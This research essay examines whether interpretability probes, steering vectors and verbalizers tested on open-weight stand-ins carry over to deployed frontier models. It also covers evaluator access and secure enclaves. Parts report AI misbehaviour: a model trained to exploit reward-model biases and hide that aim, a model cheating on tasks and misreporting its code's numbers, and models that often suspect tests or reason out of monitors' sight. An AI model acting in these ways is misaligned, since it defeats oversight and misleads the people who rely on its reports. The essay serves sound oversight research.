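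In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for similar planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They made steering vectors by comparing lines that end in different sounds, then added a vector at a single token near the end of the first line. This could change the rhyme in models as small as 1 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal.

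However, steering was generally most effective on the last word of the first line, not on the line break as in Claude. Steering there might only change which sound the model looks back to when it reaches the rhyming word, without any plan for the second line. Maar and colleagues also have evidence that is harder to explain this way. When they removed the first line and the final rhyming word and asked the model to complete the rest, it supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had to some extent made that rhyme more likely.

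*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested both whether the line break in a poem carries information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses it. Ma and Rui trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes could read the rhyme much better from the line break than from the token after it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme (activation patching). This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

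The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other two models is clear. Five attention heads in Gemma accounted for most of the effect. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B, so size alone can't explain why only Gemma resembles Claude here.

Tests on smaller models agree that planning at the line break is uncommon. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones often identified the rhyming sound early, and steering could change it, but they did not clearly choose the words before the new rhyme to lead up to it. The models planned better over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this kind of task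 consistently, although the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models showed early signs of the same mechanism.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole residual stream at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Steering had an effect only right before the rhyming word. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where Claude's mechanism appears, not as a refutation. The models were far smaller than Claude, and Jacopin had to find the features differently.

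A reviewer who repeated Anthropic's experiment would have confirmed its result with Gemma 3 27B but found nothing at the line break with Llama 3.1 70B.

### Kinds of training and less similar architectures

Most stand-ins have had some post-training, but it usually differs from the deployed model's. Armstrong and colleagues tested an extreme case of this difference by transferring their correctness and sentiment instruments between instruction-tuned models and four base models, which had only been pretrained. With relevant prompts, recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for the science questions. Maar and colleagues could also steer rhymes in base models, although the instruction-tuned versions rhymed better.

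Pretraining alone apparently gives models much of what these instruments detect. That is encouraging for a deception probe that relies on a general representation of true and false statements. It is weaker evidence about tendencies that post-training creates, and the introspection experiments suggest that some abilities appear only at that stage. Armstrong and colleagues also did not use base models in their refusal tests, so their strongest evidence about steering comes only from instruction-tuned models.

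There is less evidence about unusual architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B are all mixture-of-experts models, and the steering and introspection results on them show that researchers can apply the usual methods to this architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared a mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B, with a Qwen-based model that is not one. But none of these experiments compared a mixture-of-experts model with an otherwise similar ordinary one, so it is hard to say what difference the architecture makes.

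Both designs have a residual stream, which may be why methods that only read it or add to it still work. Tracing circuits could be harder, because the components involved change from token to token.

LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering can control refusal in this model too. But LLaDA is still built on a transformer, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed the transferability of interpretability methods to non-transformer models as an open problem.

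### What has carried over so far

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024, such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, with at most about 70 billion parameters. The newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models studied are mostly smaller than that. Developers now make safety claims about models that are far more capable and have probably had much more reinforcement learning. Applying these results to such models means extrapolating in both capability and training.

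| What researchers tried to carry over | Models | How well it carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Method: building a refusal direction (Armstrong and colleagues) | 11 models, 1B–72B | Worked in 10, but the best depth and strength differed |
| Instrument: a refusal direction, through a linear map (Armstrong and colleagues) | 100 pairs from the same 11 models | 54% recovery with ordinary prompts, 102% with relevant ones, 2% with arithmetic only |
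| Instrument: a direction that stops refusals (*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*) | Llama 3.2 1B to larger Llamas and small Qwens | 84–89% success on Llama, 20–29% on Qwen |
| Instrument: a sycophancy vector (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-8B | Very similar behaviour |
| Method: switching between English and Chinese by steering (*Steering the Language Axis*) | Four families | Worked in all, at different layers |
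| Finding: heads that attend to the previous token (Trott) | Pythia, 14M–410M | Consistent timing, less consistent position |
| Finding: Claude's line-break counting (T-Tech) | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Present in most families, weak in GPT-2, and at different layers |
| Finding: Claude's use of the line break to plan a rhyme (Ma and Rui) | Qwen3 to 32B, Gemma 3 to 27B, Llama 3 to 70B | Only in Gemma 3 27B |

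## Which open models should be used, and how many are enough?

The rhyming experiments show that the choice of stand-in can determine the result. Reviewers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what a stand-in must have in common with the deployed model, and by testing more than one stand-in.

### What a stand-in should match

Above all, a stand-in needs to have the property the method is meant to detect. Mistral-7B was a poor test of refusal directions because it seldom refused harmful requests. A reviewer testing a method for detecting evaluation awareness should look for models that recognise when they are being tested, such as GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, even if another open model is more like Claude in size or design. If no open model shows the behaviour, the reviewer can plant it in one, though planted behaviours may be easier to detect than natural ones.

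A stand-in model's capabilities also matter. On science questions, the correctness directions that Armstrong and colleagues built raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 58% to 93% but lowered Llama 3.2 1B's from 37% to 34%. On questions about common misconceptions, the method raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30% to 73%, so it may have failed on the science questions because the model didn't know enough science. A reviewer who had tested only the smaller model on only the science questions could have wrongly dismissed the method.

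The next criterion is the kind of post-training, because many of the tendencies that worry safety researchers probably arise during it. An early snapshot of OLMo, which couldn't yet detect injected thoughts, would have been a misleading stand-in for a finished assistant. A close match may be hard to find. The Interconnects newsletter post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could gain an advantage from reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. A stand-in without such training might lack the habits it creates, possibly including flattery.

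Attention and expert structure matter less for probes and steering vectors, which use only the residual stream. The evidence that attention type changes interpretability results is also mixed. But if the developer's claim is about a particular circuit, this criterion should probably rank higher.

Size matters least when choosing a stand-in model. Refusal directions carried over well between models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Pythia-410M placed line breaks better than a GPT-2 model several times larger. Small models often lack a relevant capability, but a reviewer can test for it directly instead of guessing from the number of parameters.

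### What outsiders can find out

Anyone can find an open-weight model's parameter count and attention type in its released files, while developers of proprietary models usually keep these details secret. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) uses such released details to compare the designs of ten open models from January and February 2026.

| Criterion | What outsiders can learn about a proprietary model |
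|---|---|
| Behaviour and capabilities | A good deal, by prompting it, but not what the model recognises or intends without showing it |
| Post-training | The general approach, but rarely the data or what the training rewarded |
| Attention and expert structure | Usually little |
| Size | Usually little |

The most important criterion is whether the stand-in shares the property being studied, and this is also the easiest for an outsider to check if the property shows up in behavior. For example, a reviewer can give both models a coding task without any means of running code, and count how often each claims to have run it. If the property shows up only in the activations, as unspoken suspicion of a test would, the reviewer has to rely on the developer's own readings to decide whether the stand-in is suitable.

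Regulators might be able to check how closely an open model matches the deployed one, which outside reviewers can only guess at. Under the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, developers document their models and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They also give some of it to companies that build products on the models. The recipients have to keep it confidential, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing it.

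### How close the best open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models are behind proprietary ones. For each open model, Raschka finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The real gap may be larger, because labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

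The gap also depends on the ability. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months for the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

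Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. One possible reason is that the public questions, or similar ones, influenced how developers trained the open models. A reviewer who chooses a stand-in by its public scores could therefore overestimate how capable it is.

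Kimi K3.1 Pro seems an obvious stand-in for Fable 5.1, the model on which Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder, because the two are on par by Raschka's measure. But it has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at one byte per parameter, its weights take up 3 terabytes, about 43 times as much as those of a 70-billion-parameter model. Training an autoencoder for it would presumably take far more computing power than training one for Gemma 3 27B did.

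Most reviewers therefore use smaller or older models, for which the gap is much longer than three months. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, but it was almost two years old when the introspection experiment failed in May 2026.

### Why equal scores don't mean similar internals

Two models that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly may have as few as 20 correct answers in common. Models with the same score on an index that averages many benchmarks can differ even more, since one may be better at mathematics and the other at coding.

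Two models can give identical answers but produce them in different ways. For example, the models that learned planted quirks from other models' answers behaved much like their teachers, but an activation oracle was far less useful for finding the quirks in these models than in their teachers.

Benchmarks also mostly measure what a model can do, while many safety claims are about what it tends to do. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 is little help in predicting whether it would invent the result of an experiment, as Fable 5.1 did. Comparing the two models on that behaviour would be a better guide, though it wouldn't show that they represent the behaviour internally in the same way.

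### How many successes would be convincing?

Suppose a method works on ten open models out of ten. If these models were independent draws from a population that included the deployed model, the formula for a count of zero would give an upper limit on the failure rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

A method that succeeds on ten out of ten models could still fail on 26% of models, since at that failure rate ten successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. By the same standard, five out of five is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 20 out of 20 with a rate of up to 14%. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring this upper limit below 5%.

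In practice, models are not independent samples. Many come from the same family, and some even share a pretrained model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is Kimi K3 with further post-training, so testing both mostly repeats the same test. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same web text, and some are trained on other models' answers. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on the output of its own R1.

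If the ten models came from two families of five, and all the models in a family always succeeded or failed together, the reviewer would have only two independent draws, and the limit on the failure rate would be 78%. In practice, the limit for such a sample is probably between 26% and 78%, depending on how similar the models in each family are.

Armstrong and colleagues had a related problem, because each of their models appeared in many source-target pairs. They calculated their uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, which made the intervals two to three times wider. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, their 100 pairs for refusal steering gave about as much information as 11 to 25 independent pairs. With a map from ordinary prompts, average recovery was 54%, with an interval from 37% to 70%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because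 it treats Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as independent, and nine of the 11 models come from just three families.

Similarity between models isn't always bad for the reviewer. If a method works on ten models because they all learned from the same web text, and the deployed model learned from that text too, the method will probably work there as well. The worst case is when the stand-ins share something that the deployed model lacks. Trott mentions a similar weakness in cognitive science, which has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. A reviewer may not learn much about Claude by adding more Llama models, just as researchers don't learn how other people think by studying more of these speakers.

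### Predicting the next model

Counting successes and failures discards information when each test produces a score. Suppose a reviewer builds a deception probe on each of five models and measures the area under the curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive statement higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.68.

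The mean is 0.85, and the standard deviation s, which measures how much the models differ, is 0.110. If scores across models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the models are independent, the 95% interval for the average over all such models is:

mean ± t · s / √n = 0.85 ± 2.776 × 0.110 / √5 = 0.71 to 0.99

Here n is the number of models, and t is a standard value that allows for the small sample. It is 2.776 for five models. This interval might seem to show that the probe works fairly well, but it describes the average model, and the developer's claim is about one particular model. A prediction interval describes where the next model's score is likely to fall:

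mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n) = 0.85 ± 2.776 × 0.110 × √1.2 = 0.51 to 1.19

A score can't exceed 1, so the interval effectively runs from 0.51 to 1. The five results are therefore compatible with a probe that is nearly useless on the deployed model, even though it did better than chance on every model tested.

The impossible upper end also shows that the normality assumption is only approximate, and five results are too few to check it. Repeating the calculation on log-odds, which keep every score between 0 and 1, gives an interval from 0.33 to 0.99. A score below 0.5 would mean that the probe tended to rank honest statements as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Such a reversal is plausible, since emotion vectors had opposite steering effects in Claude and Llama.

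We can do a simpler calculation without assuming a bell curve. If the next model is no different in kind from the first five, each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next one has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring below 0.68, ignoring ties.

Using more models helps, but only up to a point. The table shows what would happen if the mean and spread stayed the same as the sample grew.

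| Number of models | 95% interval for the average | Lower end of the interval for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 upward | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.85 exactly | 0.63 |

Even with an unlimited number of models, the reviewer would know the average exactly but couldn't rule out a score of 0.63 for the next one, because the models themselves differ. Some of the spread may be noise from having too few test statements, which a larger test set would reduce. The rest will remain until the reviewer finds out why the probe did so much worse on one model than on the others. If the probe did badly only on models trained without reinforcement learning, for example, the low score would be much less worrying for a deployed model that had plenty of it. But with only five models, a reviewer could find many such explanations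 after the fact, so it would be wise to test the explanation on new models.

A single model is enough to refute a claim about all models. To estimate how much a method's performance varies, testing one model from each of five to ten families seems reasonable, since most of the benefit shown in the table comes from the first five to ten. At least one of them should be as capable as the reviewer can afford to run. The reviewer should publish every score, because an average of 0.85 would hide the 0.68. No realistic number of open models can show that the failure rate is below 5%, since that would take 59 independent models and there probably aren't that many.

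### The EU's rule for relying on a similar model

The EU's Code of Practice already lets developers use one model's safety record to support a conclusion about another in one situation. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's page about the Code. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most advanced models have independent outside evaluators test each model unless it is a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that compares well with a "safe reference model".

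The comparison is specific to one type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The reference model has to meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures.
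- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A developer automatically has sufficient visibility into its own models. The same applies to another company's model if the developer has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.

The new model has to meet further conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
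- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences in characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The official text lists architecture among the characteristics in the last condition, but a web version, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaves it out. The developer must also allow a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty, such as missing information about the reference model.

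These conditions suit someone who knows both models well. An outside reviewer can inspect every parameter of the stand-in but knows little about the deployed model, and might know of no relevant differences only because the developer hasn't published them. This is the extrapolator's circle again. A safety margin wide enough to cover everything the reviewer doesn't know would make the comparison nearly worthless.

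The benchmark condition is also a problem because Fable 5.2 scores well above every open model on Raschka's index. Fable 5.1 is closer to Kimi K3.1 Pro overall, but open models are further behind on cybersecurity benchmarks, which are the relevant ones for the risk of cyberattacks.

Few open models would qualify as reference models. Llama 3.1 was on the market before July 2025, but it is much less capable than current deployed models. To qualify, newer models need a completed assessment and a report to the AI Office. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai aren't on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code, so their latest models probably have no such report.

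The rule is about how dangerous a model is, and a reviewer who only wants to know whether a probe works has no legal reason to satisfy it. The amount of information it requires is still a useful standard, because a claim that two models are similar internally is at least as hard to support as a claim about how dangerous they are. A developer could come much closer to meeting that standard than the reviewer could with the same stand-in, since it can download the open model and already has full access to its own. But if the developer's comparison satisfies the Code, no outside evaluator has to test the new model, which leaves the AI Office to judge whether the two models are similar.

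## What about the deployed model stays untested, and what would test it?

Some questions concern only the deployed model, or the particular tool its developer ran on it, so a reviewer can't answer them by testing more open models. Most of these questions can be tested fairly directly. Some tests require access to the model's internals, but for others the developer only has to run a tool it already has on a few hundred prompts.

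### The developer's own tool

Anthropic's reassuring readings of Fable 5.1 came from an autoencoder that outsiders have never examined. Outsiders also usually can't check which layer a developer's probe reads, how strong the developer's steering vector is, or what score counts as an alarm. These choices can matter a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal steering worked perfectly at some layers and barely at all at another.

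The developer could let a reviewer test the tool without handing it over. The reviewer writes a set of prompts and keeps them secret until the developer has finalized the tool and its settings. The developer then runs the tool on the prompts and returns every output. Before they start, the reviewer can publish a hash of the prompts, and the developer can publish a hash of the tool. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does, so each side can prove afterwards that it changed nothing.

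A developer that saw the prompts early could adjust the tool until it did well on them. The reviewer needs every output because a selection can make a poor tool look good. For example, a verbalizer that correctly describes a prompt's theme 30% of the time would get about 60 of 200 prompts right. If the developer returned only 40 of those 60, the tool would appear perfect.

Some prompts should have a known right answer. For example, a user could mention night shifts, a ward and a drug round, and the reviewer could check whether the verbalizer describes a nurse. Other prompts should be ordinary, to measure false alarms. Rewording some prompts would show how stable the readings are.

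One existing arrangement gives reviewers much less information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI assured METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance takes the developer almost no effort, but the reviewer can't check it. Returning a few hundred outputs would take little more effort, since the developer has already done most of the work by building the tool.

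### Planting a behaviour in a copy of the deployed model

A tool that reads facts from a prompt might still miss a tendency the model acquired in training. The developer can test for this by planting a behaviour in a copy of the deployed model and asking people who haven't been told what the behaviour is to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

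Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgement and scores their answers during training. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents saying that reward models make these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, and they also trained it never to admit this aim.

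Four teams then investigated the model without knowing anything about this training. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded after finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

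One researcher on the best-performing team found that data in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features they activated until it found one for biases in reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, which makes the team's success weaker evidence that the autoencoder had extracted a secret from the model.

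The autoencoder was more useful when the investigation started from the behaviour. While the model wrote an omelette recipe with chocolate, its active features included some about biases in reward models. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. Searching the training data for texts similar to the recipe returns only more recipes.

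Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams. The three successes also don't give a detection rate for any one tool, because the teams could combine several techniques and all of them studied the same model. That model was probably easier to audit than one with a natural fault, since its training data described its aim in words. In the comments on a forum version of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one of the researchers agrees that this was plausibly important for all the techniques they studied. A tendency that emerged during reinforcement learning might not be described in any training documents.

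To support a safety claim, a developer would need a larger version of this exercise that tests one method at a time. It could plant ten different behaviours in ten copies of the deployed model, give ten more copies a similar amount of harmless training, and ask reviewers to tell the two groups apart using only that method. Even if the method flagged all ten planted copies and none of the others, by the formula for a count of zero it could still miss up to 26% of such behaviours and falsely flag up to 26% of harmless copies.

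Those limits are fairly wide, but they apply to the deployed model, so nobody has to argue that it resembles Gemma or Llama. The developer should vary how it plants the behaviours, since the white-box tools in AuditBench worked better on some kinds of training than others. It would also help if an independent organisation chose the behaviours and graded the answers. In Anthropic's exercise, the team that trained the model did the grading.

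In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses related evidence to support its conclusion that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. One of the four supporting claims is about Anthropic's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which presumably includes training models to misbehave on purpose. Anthropic says this experience alone shows only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Outside reviewers could strengthen this part of the argument by taking part in the tests.

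### Ways in which the deployed model may differ

The deployed model may often do something that the stand-ins rarely do, such as suspect that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which covered AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

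A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, but when it does so in about 96% of runs, it is difficult to compare its behaviour with and without suspicion. In 1,000 runs, the model would raise the question in all but about 40. If it misbehaved in 5% of those 40, the reviewer would have two cases to study. A deception probe trained on these runs would also have almost no examples of the model deceiving someone without wondering about a test, which is the situation that matters most after release.

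The deployed model may also do more of its reasoning internally than the stand-in does. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write down their working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The open models in the outside tests of autoencoders could solve few competition problems this way. A verbalizer that can describe a short internal calculation might not be able to describe a much longer one.

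AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences can grow quickly. It concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. Results on an older stand-in may therefore be too optimistic, even if they were accurate at the time.

Training can also change the internal representations that a method reads. Suppose a developer rewarded its model for low scores on a deception probe. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to represent deception in a way that the probe misses. A reviewer couldn't tell which had happened by testing stand-ins that never had such training. The developer could at least tell reviewers whether a tool's readings had influenced the model's training, even indirectly, such as by helping staff decide which training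 examples to remove.

### Checking predictions with prompts

Reviewers who can only prompt the deployed model can use stand-ins to predict its behaviour. Suppose several stand-ins cheat more when a reviewer steers them to be less suspicious that they are being tested. If this suspicion also restrains the deployed model, that model should cheat less when a prompt mentions a test and more on tasks that don't look like tests.

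peralice's results for Fable 5.2 fit this prediction fairly well. Mentioning a benchmark greatly reduced the model's cheating in one environment. On a larger set of environments, many of them apparently designed to tempt a model, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But peralice also tried a task from an existing coding benchmark that had exploitable flaws, and Fable 5.2 did cheat on that one. A single task is only weak evidence, of course.

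The behavioural results need careful checking too. Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its code, and peralice at first thought some of the cheating reports were false alarms because the model's account of its work sounded innocent.

A prediction is a weak test of a method if it would probably come true even if the method didn't work. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a steering method works on the deployed model. The prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the method works and a 60% chance if it doesn't, since models might behave better in tests for many reasons. A correct prediction raises the reviewer's confidence in the method only from 50% to 60%, while a wrong one lowers it to 20%. If a more specific prediction had the same 90% chance of coming true if the method worked but only a 20% chance if it didn't, a correct result would raise the reviewer's confidence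 to 82%.

Prompting can confirm a pattern in the model's behaviour, but it can't show what happened inside the model, however specific the prediction is. For example, the line that peralice added might have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave well without making it more suspicious.

If developers published some of their audit prompts along with the readings, outsiders could make more specific predictions. For Mythos 5.2, cheema explains, a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs in the readouts that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices. If the scores are accurate, adding or removing signs of a test should change the model's choices more often in high-scoring scenarios than in low-scoring ones. Anyone with the prompts and ordinary access to the model could check this. The check would directly test Anthropic's readings of its own model, unlike an experiment on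 a stand-in.

### The access that reviewers have now

When a developer runs a test on a reviewer's behalf, the reviewer still has to trust the developer's report of the result. The developer might accidentally use the wrong version of the model, for example, and the reviewer would probably never know. Direct access to the model would remove much of this doubt.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. The levels also cover how much information evaluators receive about a model, but access to the model itself matters most for interpretability.

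| Level | Access to the model | What it would allow a reviewer of an interpretability method to do |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Check predictions about behaviour |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also the probabilities of output tokens, some activations, and training on the reviewer's own data | Build a probe, or plant a behaviour and look for it |
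| AL3 (white-box) | Also the ability to view and change all activations | Repeat the developer's steering experiments and test its tools directly |

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. A reviewer can test a probe or a verbalizer with read access alone, but steering requires the ability to change activations.

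Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what GPT-5's evaluators received: early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and, for several organisations, access to its raw written reasoning. The list doesn't include activations.

Outside evaluators also have little time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough to run an existing probe, but it leaves little time to build a new tool and find out why it fails. If the period is longer, the developer may change the model before release, and the evaluators will then have tested a different version from the one released.

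Developers have understandable reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work had Google's support, list model theft, leaks of trade secrets and tampering among the risks. Even the probabilities of output tokens can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its activation vectors. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Preparing secure access takes staff time, often just before a release.

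Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. Evaluators could use an interface that never releases the model's parameters, or work at the developer's offices with accounts that expire automatically. A single contact at the company could reduce the demands on other staff.

There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough. Apollo Research proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. That access could include a version of the model that the developer has steered to be less aware of tests. Parity seems a particularly good rule for interpretability claims, because if a developer bases its safety claim on activations, the people checking that claim should presumably have them too.

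### Government testing before release

Governments sometimes get access that other reviewers don't. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, AISI has tested recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. AISI also has relevant technical experience, since it wrote vllm-lens, a public tool for capturing the activations of open models.

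But this testing is voluntary in Britain. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute to technical standards and isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. Anyone who relies on government testing in a safety argument therefore needs to state which version the government tested and what kind of access it had.

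### Secure enclaves

Developers might be more willing to allow white-box tests if reviewers never had to hold the model's weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how an audit would work in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator and provides cryptographic proof of which program it ran. The article is on the blog of Tinfoil, a company that provides the technology.

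The developer and the reviewer first agree on an analysis. The developer puts the model's weights into the enclave, and the reviewer adds the test data and code. The enclave then runs the analysis and outputs only the results both sides agreed to release. This keeps the developer's weights secret, and the reviewer can also keep the test questions secret from the developer.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight graphics processors and vllm-lens to capture the model's activations. The enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%, whereas an enclave usually slows ordinary use of a model by only 5% to 7%.

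Capturing activations slowed the job more than the enclave did. In one set of timings, the same job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with activation capture, and 2.168 seconds with both capture and the enclave. Capture alone made the job take about 3.5 times as long, mainly because vllm-lens has to switch off an optimisation that replays a recorded sequence of operations. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could recover some of the lost speed. Even without that, the slowdown seems acceptable for a few thousand prompts.

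Anyone can already download GLM-5.1, so the trial didn't put any secrets at risk. It suggests the technology works on a large model, but not that a developer would trust it with a proprietary one. The enclave's proof also covers only the weights loaded into it. To show that customers use the same model, the developer would need to publish a hash of the deployed weights and prove that its public service runs them.

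*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system and considers the basic enclave technology ready for use. But developers and reviewers would also need an interface that provides useful measurements without revealing the model's parameters. That interface is still a design that someone has to build and test. The paper suggests starting with a small pilot facility.

### Carrying a tool over with a few activations

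A developer could also send the reviewer a small set of activations. The reviewer would choose several thousand prompts, run them on an open model, and ask the developer to run them on the deployed model and record one layer. The reviewer could then fit a linear map between the two models, as Armstrong and colleagues did between open ones. To read the deployed model with a tool built on the open one, the map would run from the deployed model's activation y to the open model's activation x, with a table of numbers B and an offset c:

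x ≈ yB + c

The developer would also provide activations from the transcripts behind its safety claim. The reviewer would translate these and read them with a probe or verbalizer built on the open model, which would give a second reading that doesn't depend on the developer's tool.

Little data would be needed. If each activation consisted of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, one activation for each of the 5,432 prompts in Armstrong and colleagues' refusal test would take about 109 megabytes, compared with terabytes for the weights of a large model.

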